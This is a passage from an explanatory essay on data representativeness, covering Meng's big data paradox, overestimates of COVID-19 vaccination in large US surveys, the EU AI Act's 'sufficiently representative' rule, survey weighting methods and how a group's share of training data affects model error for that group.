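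Meanwhile, the usual margin of error shrinks as the sample grows. For 250,000 responses it is about 0.2 points, even though the survey's figure would be 13 points from the truth. Meng named this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In a large study of the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. At that level, responses from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

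The identity is exact however the data were collected, provided the recorded answers are true. In practice, however, researchers cannot calculate ρ from the data alone, because everyone in the data has R equal to 1. They also need the true average from an outside source, and they run surveys because such sources don't cover every question.

### Three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

The 2021 vaccination campaign provided such a source, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count of adults with at least one dose to the estimates of three online surveys. The table gives the overestimates in mid-May 2021, with ranges that allow for a 5 percent error in either direction in the CDC's figures.

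| Survey | Typical size | How it found people | Overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 (14–20) |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | 14 (11–17) |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4.2 (1–7) |

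The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the two large surveys' intervals almost never did. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021, a week of responses to the Facebook survey was equivalent to a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

A natural explanation for the Facebook survey's overestimate is that it had too few of the people who were slowest to be vaccinated. Its weights adjusted for age and gender but not education or race. In late March, adults with no education beyond high school made up 21 percent of its weighted sample and 39 percent of the population. Black adults made up 6 percent of the sample and 12 percent of the population, and Asian adults 3 and 6 percent. White adults were over-represented by 8 percentage points. Adults with no education beyond high school and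 Black adults had below-average vaccination rates, so under-representing them pushed the estimate up.

But this accounts for only part of the error. The Household Pulse survey did weight by race and education, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. If vaccination rates at each level of education matched those Household Pulse recorded in late March, the Facebook survey's surplus of educated people would have raised its estimate by about 3 points. The same rough calculation for race gives less than 1 point. The Facebook survey's actual error at the time was 11 points.

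Most of the error must therefore have come from differences between people of the same race or education level, or from faults in the answers. Bradley and colleagues suggest political allegiance and rural residence as possible causes, since both are linked to vaccination and to answering surveys. Neither large survey asked about party or weighted by rural residence. The researchers could not test these explanations directly, but one experiment suggests that recruitment mattered more than the choice of weights. When they reweighted a wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccination by only 2 points.

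Axios–Ipsos also gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither. Only 21 of these people, at most 2 percent of respondents, appeared in the wave, but dropping them raised the estimate by half a point. That effect is far too small to explain why the other surveys did so much worse.

The comparison has weaknesses. Axios–Ipsos worded its question differently, asking whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offering "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer. Small surveys can also be badly wrong, and two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59 and found statistically significant errors in 29, most of them overestimates. There is strong evidence that size did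 not make the two very large American surveys accurate, but much weaker evidence that a survey will be accurate if it is small and careful.

### One survey, several questions

Bradley and colleagues argue that a survey that is wrong about one variable should no longer be considered representative in general, so using it for another purpose requires a separate reason to trust it. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, looked for such reasons in the same Facebook survey. Between February and May 2021, its weekly estimates of the vaccination rate were typically as accurate as those from a random sample of about 15 people. Its estimates of the week-to-week change were typically as accurate as those from a random sample of about 10,000, and its estimates of the gap between women and men were typically as accurate as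 those from a sample of about 2,000.

The reason is that errors can cancel. If a survey overstates vaccination by 12 points one week and 12.7 the next, its estimate of the change is wrong by only 0.7 points. The volunteers in the clinic example gave nearly the right difference between language groups for the same reason.

The survey's estimates of weekly change were less accurate than the equivalent of 10,000 respondents suggests. The typical error was 0.7 points, about a fifth of the true weekly rise of about 3.5 points. If errors of this size all point the same way, they add up to about 9 points over 13 weeks. That fits Bradley and colleagues' finding that the survey exaggerated the pace of vaccination as well as its level. The survey also put the gap between women and men at about 5 points when it was 7. It correctly showed that women were ahead, but its estimates of how many people of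 either sex had been vaccinated were poor.

Yang and colleagues repeated the main comparison in India, where the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. Only 40 percent of Indian adults were active Facebook users, and 76 percent of those users were men. The Indian survey's data defect correlation was about 0.004, half the American one, but the survey reached a much smaller share of the population, which made the second factor in Meng's identity about seven times as large. The correlation alone is therefore a poor way to rank datasets. A telephone survey of about 2,700 Indians a week that used probability sampling was more accurate, but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points.

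### From averages to models

Meng's identity is about averages, so it applies directly to testing a finished model, though not to the trained model itself, which is not an average. Once the model's parameters are fixed, each case in the population has a definite loss, and testing estimates the average of those losses. Suppose a diagnostic model gets 20 percent of cases wrong among 100 million patients, and its developers test it on 100,000 of them. If cases the model gets wrong are slightly less likely to reach the test set, with a correlation of −0.005, the error in the estimate is −0.005 × 31.6 × 0.4, or −6.3 points. The developers would measure an error rate of 13.7 percent and be very confident in it because the test set is so large.

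The same reasoning applies within each group, so a performance gap measured on a large but self-selected test set can be too wide, too narrow or, if the errors cancel, about right.

Training is harder to analyse, and what follows is an inference from the identity, not a result that Meng proved. For any setting of the parameters, the identity describes how far the average loss on the training data is from the average loss on the population. But training searches for the setting with the lowest loss. If selection into the data raised the loss equally at every setting, training would choose the same setting and the bias would not harm the fitted model.

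Suppose spending rises with income along the same straight line for everyone, apart from random scatter. A dataset with too many rich people will overstate average spending, but a line fitted to it will still be about right. If a dataset instead over-represents big spenders at every income level, the line will be too high. Both datasets have a nonzero data defect correlation for spending, but only the second produces a bad model. The identity applies exactly to the fitted parameter only in special cases. One is a model that predicts the same number for everyone and learns it by minimising squared error, because that number is the average of the training data.

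Meng left individual predictions to a later paper and described estimates other than averages as an open problem. Yang and colleagues list the restriction to averages as a limitation of their study. So the finding that 250,000 responses can estimate an average only as accurately as 15 random ones does not show that a model trained on 250,000 volunteers is as bad as one trained on 15 people.

Data that accurately described the past may also misrepresent the people a model will be used on in future. Chasalow and Levy recount how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. The customers' advocates argued that the Civil War had broken the link between past and future, so mortality rates could change and the figures might not represent future customers.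 They also argued that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed, an objection that better sampling could not answer.

### "Sufficiently representative" in EU law

Article 10(3) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used.

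The requirement was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July to postpone it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

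The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed other parts of Article 10 but not paragraph 3. It also widened a permission to process sensitive data and moved it to a new Article 4a. The permission affects whether anyone can check compliance, because a developer needs some record of ethnicity to count how many members of an ethnic group are in a dataset or to measure how well a model works for them. Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Developers of other AI systems and organisations that use high-risk ones may do the same under similar conditions, but Article 4a does not require them to.

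Most of Kruskal and Mosteller's meanings of "representative" fit Article 10(3) poorly. If the word were only general acclaim for the data, the rule would require nothing. No dataset can be a complete miniature of the population, and requiring the absence of all selective forces would rule out nearly every training set. A typical case is no use for a law concerned with differences between groups. Coverage would be too easy to satisfy, since one record from each group would be enough.

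Ochsner offers the most workable reading, that data are representative if they support an accurate enough estimate of a particular quantity for a particular population. The Act specifies the population by referring to the intended purpose and the people affected, but it does not specify the quantity or how accurate the estimate must be. Technical standards could specify both, but the amending law cites their late arrival as one reason why compliance has been harder than expected.

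The right test set depends on which quantity it is meant to estimate. Suppose a company tests a hiring tool on 1,000 past applicants, and 1 percent of applicants belong to a particular ethnic group. A proportional test set contains ten of them. If the tool misjudges two of the ten, its true error rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 56 percent. That test set is sufficiently representative for estimating the tool's accuracy across all applicants, but it includes far too few members of the group to show whether the tool discriminates against them. A test set with 500 members of the group would be large enough to show this, but it would give the wrong overall accuracy unless the company weighted the results. Article 10(3) does not specify which of the two test sets the company needs.

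## What survey weights can and cannot repair

Premise 3 is that developers can weight away whatever imbalance remains in their data. Survey researchers have corrected samples this way for decades, and under the right conditions it works very well. Instead of a plain average of the answers, they calculate

weighted average = sum of (weight × answer) ÷ sum of weights

The hard part is finding the right weights.

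### Known chances of selection

The simplest weights come from the design of the sample. If everyone has a known chance of being selected, each person's weight is one divided by that chance. Suppose the city with the online clinic has a million adults, 10,000 of whom speak the minority language. Drawing 500 people from each group gives minority speakers one chance in 20 and everyone else one chance in 1,980. Each minority speaker in the sample therefore has a weight of 20 and represents 20 adults, while every other respondent has a weight of 1,980 and represents 1,980. The weights of all 1,000 respondents add up to a million.

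These inverse-probability weights remove the bias from unequal selection on every question in the survey, without requiring any assumption about how the answers vary with language. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (Sen and Lahiri, 2026) gives three requirements for this: a list of the whole target population, a known and nonzero chance of selection for everyone on it, and answers from the people selected.

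Few surveys meet the last requirement. Some polls pick households at random and interview one adult in each, so an adult in a four-adult household is a quarter as likely to be chosen as someone living alone and should get four times the weight. *Rejoinder* (2007), part of a debate among statisticians about weighting, examined three US pre-election polls from 1988 and found that larger households were also more likely to respond, so their theoretical weights were too large. Survey researchers therefore usually start with the design weights, adjust them for nonresponse, and then adjust again to match known facts about the population.

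### Matching a known population

Post-stratification is the most direct way to match a population. The researcher divides the population into cells, such as graduates and non-graduates, and gives everyone in a cell the same weight:

weight = cell's share of the population ÷ cell's share of the respondents

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they hold a passport. Graduates are half of the population but 80 percent of the respondents.

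| | Share of population | Respondents | Hold a passport | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50% | 800 | 70% | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 | 500 |
| Non-graduates | 50% | 200 | 40% | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 | 500 |

The raw estimate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 percent. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 percent, which is correct if the respondents in each cell are typical of the population in that cell.

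With several traits, post-stratification needs the population share of every combination, and many combinations will have few respondents or none. Raking, which dates from the 1940s, needs only the population total for each trait. Suppose the 800 graduates are 500 men and 300 women, the 200 non-graduates are 100 men and 100 women, and the population is half men and half women. Raking first applies the education weights, which leaves men with 56 percent of the weighted total. It then scales men down and women up to half each, which lowers graduates to 49 percent. A second correction for education brings graduates back to 50 percent and leaves men at 50.1 percent. The procedure repeats until both sets of totals match the population.

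Raking can match the totals and still get the combinations wrong. In this example it puts graduate men at 28 percent of the weighted sample, though they might be 25 percent of the population. The polling company YouGov warns that this can be "a disaster" when traits are correlated and the sample is badly skewed. Minority respondents tend to be well educated, so raking on race and education separately often leaves minorities looking better educated than everyone else.

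In online opt-in surveys, which people join by choice, each person's chance of selection is unknown. Researchers can estimate these chances with propensity weighting. They combine the respondents with a reference dataset that describes the population, then fit a model that predicts which of the two each record came from. Respondents who look more typical of the survey than of the population get small weights, and those who look more typical of the population get large ones. The method can handle many traits at once, but the accuracy of the estimated chances is limited by which traits the model includes.

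### The cost in precision

After weighting, the 200 non-graduates supply half of the estimate, so chance variation among them matters more. Kish's design effect, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, measures the loss. For n respondents with weights w,

design effect = n × sum of w² ÷ (sum of w)²

In the passport survey, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5. The design effect is therefore 1,000 × 1,562.5 ÷ 1,000² = 1.56. Dividing the 1,000 respondents by the design effect gives an effective sample size of 640, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 640 people chosen at random. The margin of error grows from about 3.1 points to 3.9. The result is approximate because Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, *balance*, 2023).

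Weighting removes far more error than it adds here. The raw estimate has a bias of 9 points and a variance of about 2.3, for an expected squared error of 83. The weighted estimate has no bias and a variance of about 3.9, so its expected squared error is also about 3.9. But if graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to hold passports, there would be no bias to correct, and the same weights would only increase the variance. Because very large weights can add so much variance, researchers often cap them and accept a little bias in return.

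Effective sample size does not measure bias. Suppose that non-graduates with passports are 1.5 times as likely to answer the survey as non-graduates without them. Passport holders are still 40 percent of all non-graduates but now make up 50 percent of those who respond. The weights stay the same because they depend only on education, and the estimate becomes 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60 percent. The truth is still 55 percent, so 5 points of bias remain. The weighted sample contains the right share of graduates, and a researcher looking only at the sample would see no sign of this bias.

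### Four conditions

The passport example fails one of four conditions for weights to remove bias. Three of the conditions concern who is in the sample, and the fourth concerns what those people say. *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017) describes the first three.

*Every group must have some chance of entering the data.* Weights cannot correct for the absence of people who have no records, such as the residents missing from the list in the bus-route survey. A group that could have entered the data also needs at least one respondent. Researchers can merge a group that has none with a similar group, but they are then assuming that the missing people resemble the people in that similar group.

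*Respondents must resemble non-respondents within each cell.* In Meng's identity, this means the data defect correlation must be zero inside every cell. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group alone barely reduced the systematic bias. Random selection does not guarantee this resemblance if people can refuse to respond. The 2020 American National Election Study used probability sampling and got a 37 percent response rate, but Trump supporters were less likely to respond, according to a study cited by Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the comparison.

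*The population totals must be known.* If the passport researchers wrongly believed that graduates were 40 percent of the population, their estimate would be 52 percent. Caughey et al. (2020), in *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias*, treat estimating these totals as a separate task that comes before constructing weights. Totals can also go out of date. YouGov generally avoids weighting to people's current party allegiance because an old benchmark could hide a real shift in opinion.

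*The answers must be true.* A weight changes how much an answer counts and leaves the answer as it was.

Only the first condition is easy to check from the sample, and then only for groups the researcher thought to record.

### Pew's test of weighting

How far weighting falls short depends on how badly real samples break these conditions. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) measured the shortfall for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* They collected more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels in the summer of 2016 and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, on topics such as voting, smoking and household size.

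The study tested raking, propensity weighting and matching, which keeps only the respondents who most resemble members of a reference sample. It also tested four combinations of these methods. The researchers ran each procedure once with basic demographics (age, sex, race, education and region) and once with political variables added, including party, ideology and voter registration. They repeated everything on random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 interviews to see whether sample size mattered.

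Without weights, the average bias was 8.4 percentage points. Demographic weighting reduced it to about 7.6, and adding political variables removed a further 1.4 points on average. The best procedure left 6 points, about 70 percent of the original bias. With the same variables, the more elaborate methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points.

Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews hardly helped, because the additional people differed from the population in the same ways as the first 2,000. The best procedure at 8,000 interviews was only 0.2 points better than the best at 2,000. With raking on both sets of variables, the average margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5 as the sample grew, but the bias stayed at 6.3.

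The averages combine subjects on which weighting had very different effects. For questions about political engagement, weighting on both sets of variables cut the bias from 22.3 points to 10.6, probably because the samples had too many registered voters and the weights corrected this. For questions about personal finances, weighting increased the bias. Pew Research Center explains that the respondents were better educated than the public but also poorer. Giving less weight to well-educated respondents corrected the education figures but made the sample look even poorer. Weighting on a direct measure of economic circumstances might have avoided this.

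Some of the 6 points may not be selection bias. Even after the most thorough weighting, the samples overstated turnout in the 2014 elections by 17 points, and some people probably claimed to have voted when they had not. The vendors had also filled demographic quotas before weighting, which left demographic weights less to correct. The study is therefore better evidence of what weights add to a typical commercial sample than of how much they could correct in a sample collected without any controls.

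Later comparisons agree that opt-in samples are often less accurate, but the gap varies. Pew Research Center (2023) found that the average error across 28 benchmarks was twice as large in opt-in samples as in panels recruited by probability sampling. *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels* (Vehovar and Čehovin, 2026) compared 1,034 survey items in Slovenia with benchmarks from large traditional surveys. After weighting, the median error, as a percentage of the benchmark, was 14 percent for a probability panel and 16 percent for an opt-in panel. The same measure on Pew's American data gives 12 percent for probability panels and 29 percent for opt-in samples, so the size of the American gap does not generalize to all opt-in data.

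Accuracy also depends on what researchers want to estimate. Rohr, Silber and Felderer (2025) found that opt-in surveys were clearly less accurate on single quantities, but the differences were smaller for relationships between variables. Weighting improved accuracy somewhat.

### Better variables and better models

YouGov's main reply to critics of opt-in polling is that most companies weight on too few variables. It was responding to a 2016 Pew study in which its sample did best of nine opt-in samples and also beat Pew's own probability panel. YouGov argues that there is "nothing sacrosanct about demographics" and that researchers can weight on anything whose distribution they know, including past votes and interest in politics. The company was defending its own product, but Pew's 2018 results support its case for weighting on more than demographics.

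A second reply is that better statistical models can use many more variables. The leading example is multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, which Mercer, Lau and Kennedy did not test. It has two steps:

1. Fit a model to the survey that predicts a person's answer from their traits.
2. Use the model to predict the answer for every cell in the population, then average the predictions according to each cell's population share.

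"Multilevel" refers to how the model treats small groups. If only three respondents come from Wyoming, the model pulls its estimate for Wyoming away from their average and towards the estimates for other states. The fewer respondents a state has, the stronger the pull. The model can therefore make a prediction for a cell with no respondents, provided the survey contains similar people in other cells.

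*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) showed how well adjustment can work. It used 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people who answered polls on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. Men were 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of voters, and people under 30 were 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of voters. Before adjustment, the polls showed a landslide for Mitt Romney. Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. On the day before the election, their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 points of the result. The median error across the 50 states and Washington, DC, was 1.8 points.

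The Xbox study shows that a very unrepresentative sample can give an accurate estimate, but it met the conditions for weighting unusually well, as Mercer points out. Party allegiance predicts votes very strongly, so people within a cell mostly voted alike. The sample was so large that even the 1 percent of respondents aged 65 or over numbered about 3,400. A 2008 exit poll of 101,638 voters supplied the size of each cell, including its party make-up, which researchers usually lack. The analysis was retrospective, although it used population figures that were available before the election.

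MRP needs more information about the population than raking does. *Bounding MrP* (2026) stresses that the method requires the full joint distribution of its variables, or the population share of every combination of their values. A researcher must also build a separate model for each question, whereas one set of raking weights works for a whole survey.

MRP relies on the same assumption about people within a cell. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, reanalysed a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, 46 percent of whom had kept their surnames. MRP reduced the estimate for the United States to 29 percent, and raking reduced it to 26. Both corrections are believable only if age, education, state and decade of marriage account for the difference between the Twitter users and other married women. MRP, the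 more sophisticated method, gave the more stable estimate but matched the population less well than raking did on combinations of education and decade of marriage.

### False answers

Sen and Lahiri tested what happens when the fourth condition fails. Their data came from Pew's 2021 surveys of 29,937 American adults, about 5,000 from each of three opt-in panels and three probability panels. They compared the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions with official benchmarks.

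With Pew's own weights, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 6.9 to 10.2 points in the opt-in samples and 2.8 to 4.6 points in the probability panels. Sen and Lahiri then tried propensity weights based on age, gender, race, education and region, but the errors in all three opt-in samples grew slightly, to between 7.5 and 11.1 points.

False answers account for at least part of this. Pew had found that between 6 and 11 percent of young adults and Hispanic adults in the opt-in samples reported receiving at least three of four government benefits, such as food stamps and workers' compensation. The true figure is about 0.1 percent. Selection alone could explain this gap only if the samples over-represented such people at least 60 times. More likely, some respondents say yes to everything, perhaps to qualify for more paid surveys. If 5 percent of a sample did so,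 a benefit that 0.4 percent of adults receive would appear to reach 5.4 percent of them. Weighting can magnify the problem when false answers are concentrated among young people and the sample has too few of them, because each of those false answers then gets a larger weight.

Sen and Lahiri offer a correction, but it requires a probability survey that asks the same questions. For each question and age group, they calculated the average difference between two of the opt-in samples and two of the probability panels, then subtracted it from the third opt-in sample's figure. This reduced the third sample's typical error from 7.5 points to 4.3. Combining the corrected figures with the third probability panel gave an error of 3.2 points, slightly more than the panel's 3.1 on its own. The corrected opt-in data helped when the probability sample was small, reducing the error from 10.4 points to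 7.9 for a sample of 100 people.

The study cannot show exactly how much of the error came from false answers. Its method assumes that the propensity weights removed the selection bias, but Pew's earlier results suggest that weighting on five demographic variables would leave much of that bias in place.

Fraud has probably made the problem worse since 2021. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites a study of several online panels that found signs of AI-generated responses in 6 to 20 percent of cases, and 41 percent in one panel. Langer also notes that YouGov disowned a widely reported finding that young British adults were returning to church. Some of YouGov's fraud checks had not been working properly, and fraudulent respondents in the groups of most interest had moved the main result by a few points.

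### Information missing from training data

Weighting can repair a sample when researchers know a good deal about both the sample and the population. Developers who build a web corpus usually know much less. Nobody can calculate the chance that a particular person's writing will end up in the corpus, and for many people that chance is zero. Developers could try to estimate these chances by comparing the writers in the corpus with a reference population, but web pages seldom record a writer's age, education or income.

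Survey weights also require population totals. A census can supply the number of graduates in a country, but developers must first decide which population the corpus should match, a question Eckman and colleagues left open. Developers can still weight examples during training, but without a target population and its totals, they cannot show that the weighted corpus matches any population of people.

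Developers know some facts about the text itself, such as its language and source. Ordinary web pages make up 0.1 percent of the Dutch text in the GPT-NL corpus. To raise their share to 10 percent, the team would have to give them a weight of 100 and everything else 0.9. Kish's design effect would then be about 10.8, so the weighted corpus would estimate an average about as precisely as an unweighted one less than a tenth of its size. Weighting also would not add the smaller websites that the team never checked.

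Data from paid labellers is much closer to a survey. A company can ask labellers about their age, sex, education and country, then weight their judgments to match a population with known totals. The weights still work only if the labellers in each cell judge as other people in that cell would. A keen cyclist who chooses to label parking violations may see more of them than other people of the same age, sex and education, and demographic weights would not correct for that.

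## Does adding data from a group improve the model for that group?

A training set can be a perfect random sample of the population and still produce a model that works worse for some groups than for others, contrary to Premise 4. Developers who find such a gap often collect more records from the group their model serves badly. Sometimes this seems to work very well, as with the face-classification products that improved after *Gender Shades*. At other times it has no effect or makes the model worse.

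### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's average error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the recorded features do not fully determine the outcome. If two patients have identical records and only one dies, no model can be right about both. Bias, in its statistical sense, is the error that comes from the form of the model, as when developers fit a straight line to a curved relationship, and it remains however large the training set is. Variance is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set. It tends to be larger for small groups, because a few unusual records can change what the model learns about them. The three parts add up to the total for squared error, but the formula for right-or-wrong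 predictions needs extra coefficients because random variation sometimes turns a wrong prediction into a right one.

More records from a group mainly reduce the variance part of the model's error for that group. To reduce bias, developers need a more flexible model, and to reduce noise, they need to record something new about each person. Suppose a model's squared error for group A consists of 10 units of noise, 2 of bias and 2 of variance. Group B, which has less data, has 14 of noise, 2 of bias and 8 of variance. The gap is 24 − 14 = 10. Doubling B's data would roughly halve its variance and cut the gap to 6, but unlimited data for both groups would still leave a gap of 4 because of the difference in noise. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, no model can have the same error for both unless it uses additional information or does worse than it could for at least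 one of them.

They applied this analysis to US census records of 32,561 people, using a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model misclassified high earners as low earners more often among women than among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people narrowed that gap by 40 percent. Curves fitted to the results suggested that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in this error, and about 8 points in the opposite error, misclassifying low earners as high earners.

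Overall, however, the model made more mistakes on men, who supplied about two-thirds of the records. Men's incomes seem to be harder to predict from the recorded features. By one method, the unavoidable error was between 10 and 19 percent for men and between 4 and 7 percent for women, though the difference was less clear by other methods. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes also wasn't most accurate for the largest group. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up 3 percent of the data and white patients made up 71 percent.

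The best case for collecting more data came from a model that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Its squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Chen and colleagues extrapolated from smaller samples and estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented sex might remove the gap completely, but they did not collect the extra reviews.

### The best share for a small group

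Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training set:

group error = c² ÷ (group's records)^p + d² ÷ (all records)^q + floor

The term with c falls as the group supplies more records, and the exponent p sets how fast. The term with d falls as the whole training set grows, whichever group the records come from, because much of what a model learns from one group also applies to others. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. c, d and the floor can differ between groups.

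If the total number of records is fixed, the allocation affects only the term containing c. Suppose a minority is 10 percent of the population, p is 1, c² is 1,000 percentage points for both groups, and the developers can afford 1,000 records. The table gives the error from that term in percentage points.

| Minority's share of the training set | Error for the minority | Error for the majority | Average over the population |
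|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional) | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% (equal) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Premise 4 fails in the top row. The training set there matches the population's proportions exactly, and the two groups are equally easy to learn, but this part of the error is nine times as large for the minority as for the majority.

The middle row gives the lowest average error. To see why, write s for a group's share of the population and a for its allocation. The developers want to minimise the sum over groups of s × c² ÷ a^p. Giving a group slightly more of the training set reduces this sum at a rate of p × s × c² ÷ a^(p+1). At the best allocation, that rate must be the same for every group, because otherwise the developers could do better by moving records from a group with a low rate to one with a high rate. Therefore a^(p+1) must be proportional to s × c², which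 means

best allocation ∝ (s × c²)^(1/(p+1))

If p is 1 and both groups have the same c, the allocations are proportional to √0.1 = 0.316 and √0.9 = 0.949. The minority's allocation is 0.316 ÷ (0.316 + 0.949), or 25 percent.

A survey that estimates a single average would divide its sample differently. Neyman's 1934 rule gives each group a share of the interviews proportional to its population share times the standard deviation of its answers. A 10 percent minority gets 10 percent of the interviews if its answers vary as much as the majority's. It would get 25 percent only if its standard deviation were three times the majority's.

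The rules differ because a survey combines its group estimates into one figure. The minority's estimate has a weight of 0.1 in that figure, so its squared error is multiplied by 0.01. When a model's error rates are averaged across groups, the minority's rate is multiplied by 0.1, not 0.01, and everyone in the minority faces the full rate. Neyman's rule still suits a test set meant to measure a finished model's overall accuracy, because such a test is a survey of the model's errors.

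Neither rule is designed to treat the groups equally. The 25 percent allocation minimises average error but still leaves the minority with three times the majority's error in this example. An equal split makes the errors equal here only because both groups have the same c, and it would not remove a difference between their error floors.

### Experiments on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, each divided into two groups. The groups were photographs of animals and of vehicles, skin lesions of older and younger patients, reviews of history books and of fantasy books, online students with more and less education, and the census incomes of women and men. For each dataset, they kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share of it from zero to 100 percent.

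Average error rose when a group was nearly left out of the training set. In the photographs, the model classified animals and vehicles by whether they move by air or by land, and its average error rose sharply when animals were less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the training set. For skin lesions, average error rose when older patients were less than 20 percent. In the middle of the range, average error changed little, but the errors for individual groups could change considerably. Developers may therefore be able to help the group their model serves worst with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

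The fitted formulas differed considerably. For the photographs, a group's error depended almost entirely on its own records, so the model learned little about animals from pictures of vehicles. For the reviews, students and incomes, the total number of records mattered more.

The fitted values of p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, well below the 1 in the example above. With p at 0.5, the best allocation for a 10 percent minority falls from 25 to 19 percent, and with p at 0.1 it falls to 12 percent. These figures are rough because the derivation assumes the same p for every group, which the fits did not support, but they suggest that minimising average error often requires only modest over-representation of small groups.

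The fits were also unstable. For fantasy reviews, the estimate of c was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69. Rolf and colleagues tried using such fits to plan data collection, starting from a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews in each genre. On average, the planned allocations gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than a proportional or an equal split did, without raising overall error. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002 percent to 82 percent. A developer with only one pilot sample could not tell how far off its recommendation was.

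### Why some groups' shares hardly matter

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the training data. They used four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. They trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a new set of examples. For each way of grouping the data, they made 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy.

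The slopes on the three real-world datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that going from none of a group to all of it raises accuracy on that group by 14 percentage points. The table gives this change in points for some of the results from fine-tuning the whole model. The random splits divide the data into two meaningless groups, so they indicate how much of a change could be due to chance.

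| Task | Grouping | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | Race | −0.3 |
| | Sex | 0.4 |
| | Age | 0.9 |
| | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| | Random split | 0.0 |
| Identifying malignant skin lesions | Age | 4.9 |
| | Sex | 5.8 |
| | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| | Random split | −1.0 |
| Identifying toxic comments | Mentions gender | 2.3 |
| | Mentions race | 3.7 |
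| | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| | Random split | 0.8 |

A model may need a group's data for one task but not for another. The chest X-ray model was about as accurate on women when fine-tuned only on men as when fine-tuned only on women. For skin lesions, however, sex made a difference of nearly 6 points.

Alloula and colleagues attribute the differences to how far the first round of training has separated the groups. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and its last layer makes the prediction from that list. If the lists for men and women with the same diagnosis are similar, whatever the last layer learns from men will also work for women. Frontal and side X-rays of the same disease look different and produce different lists, so the model needs examples of both.

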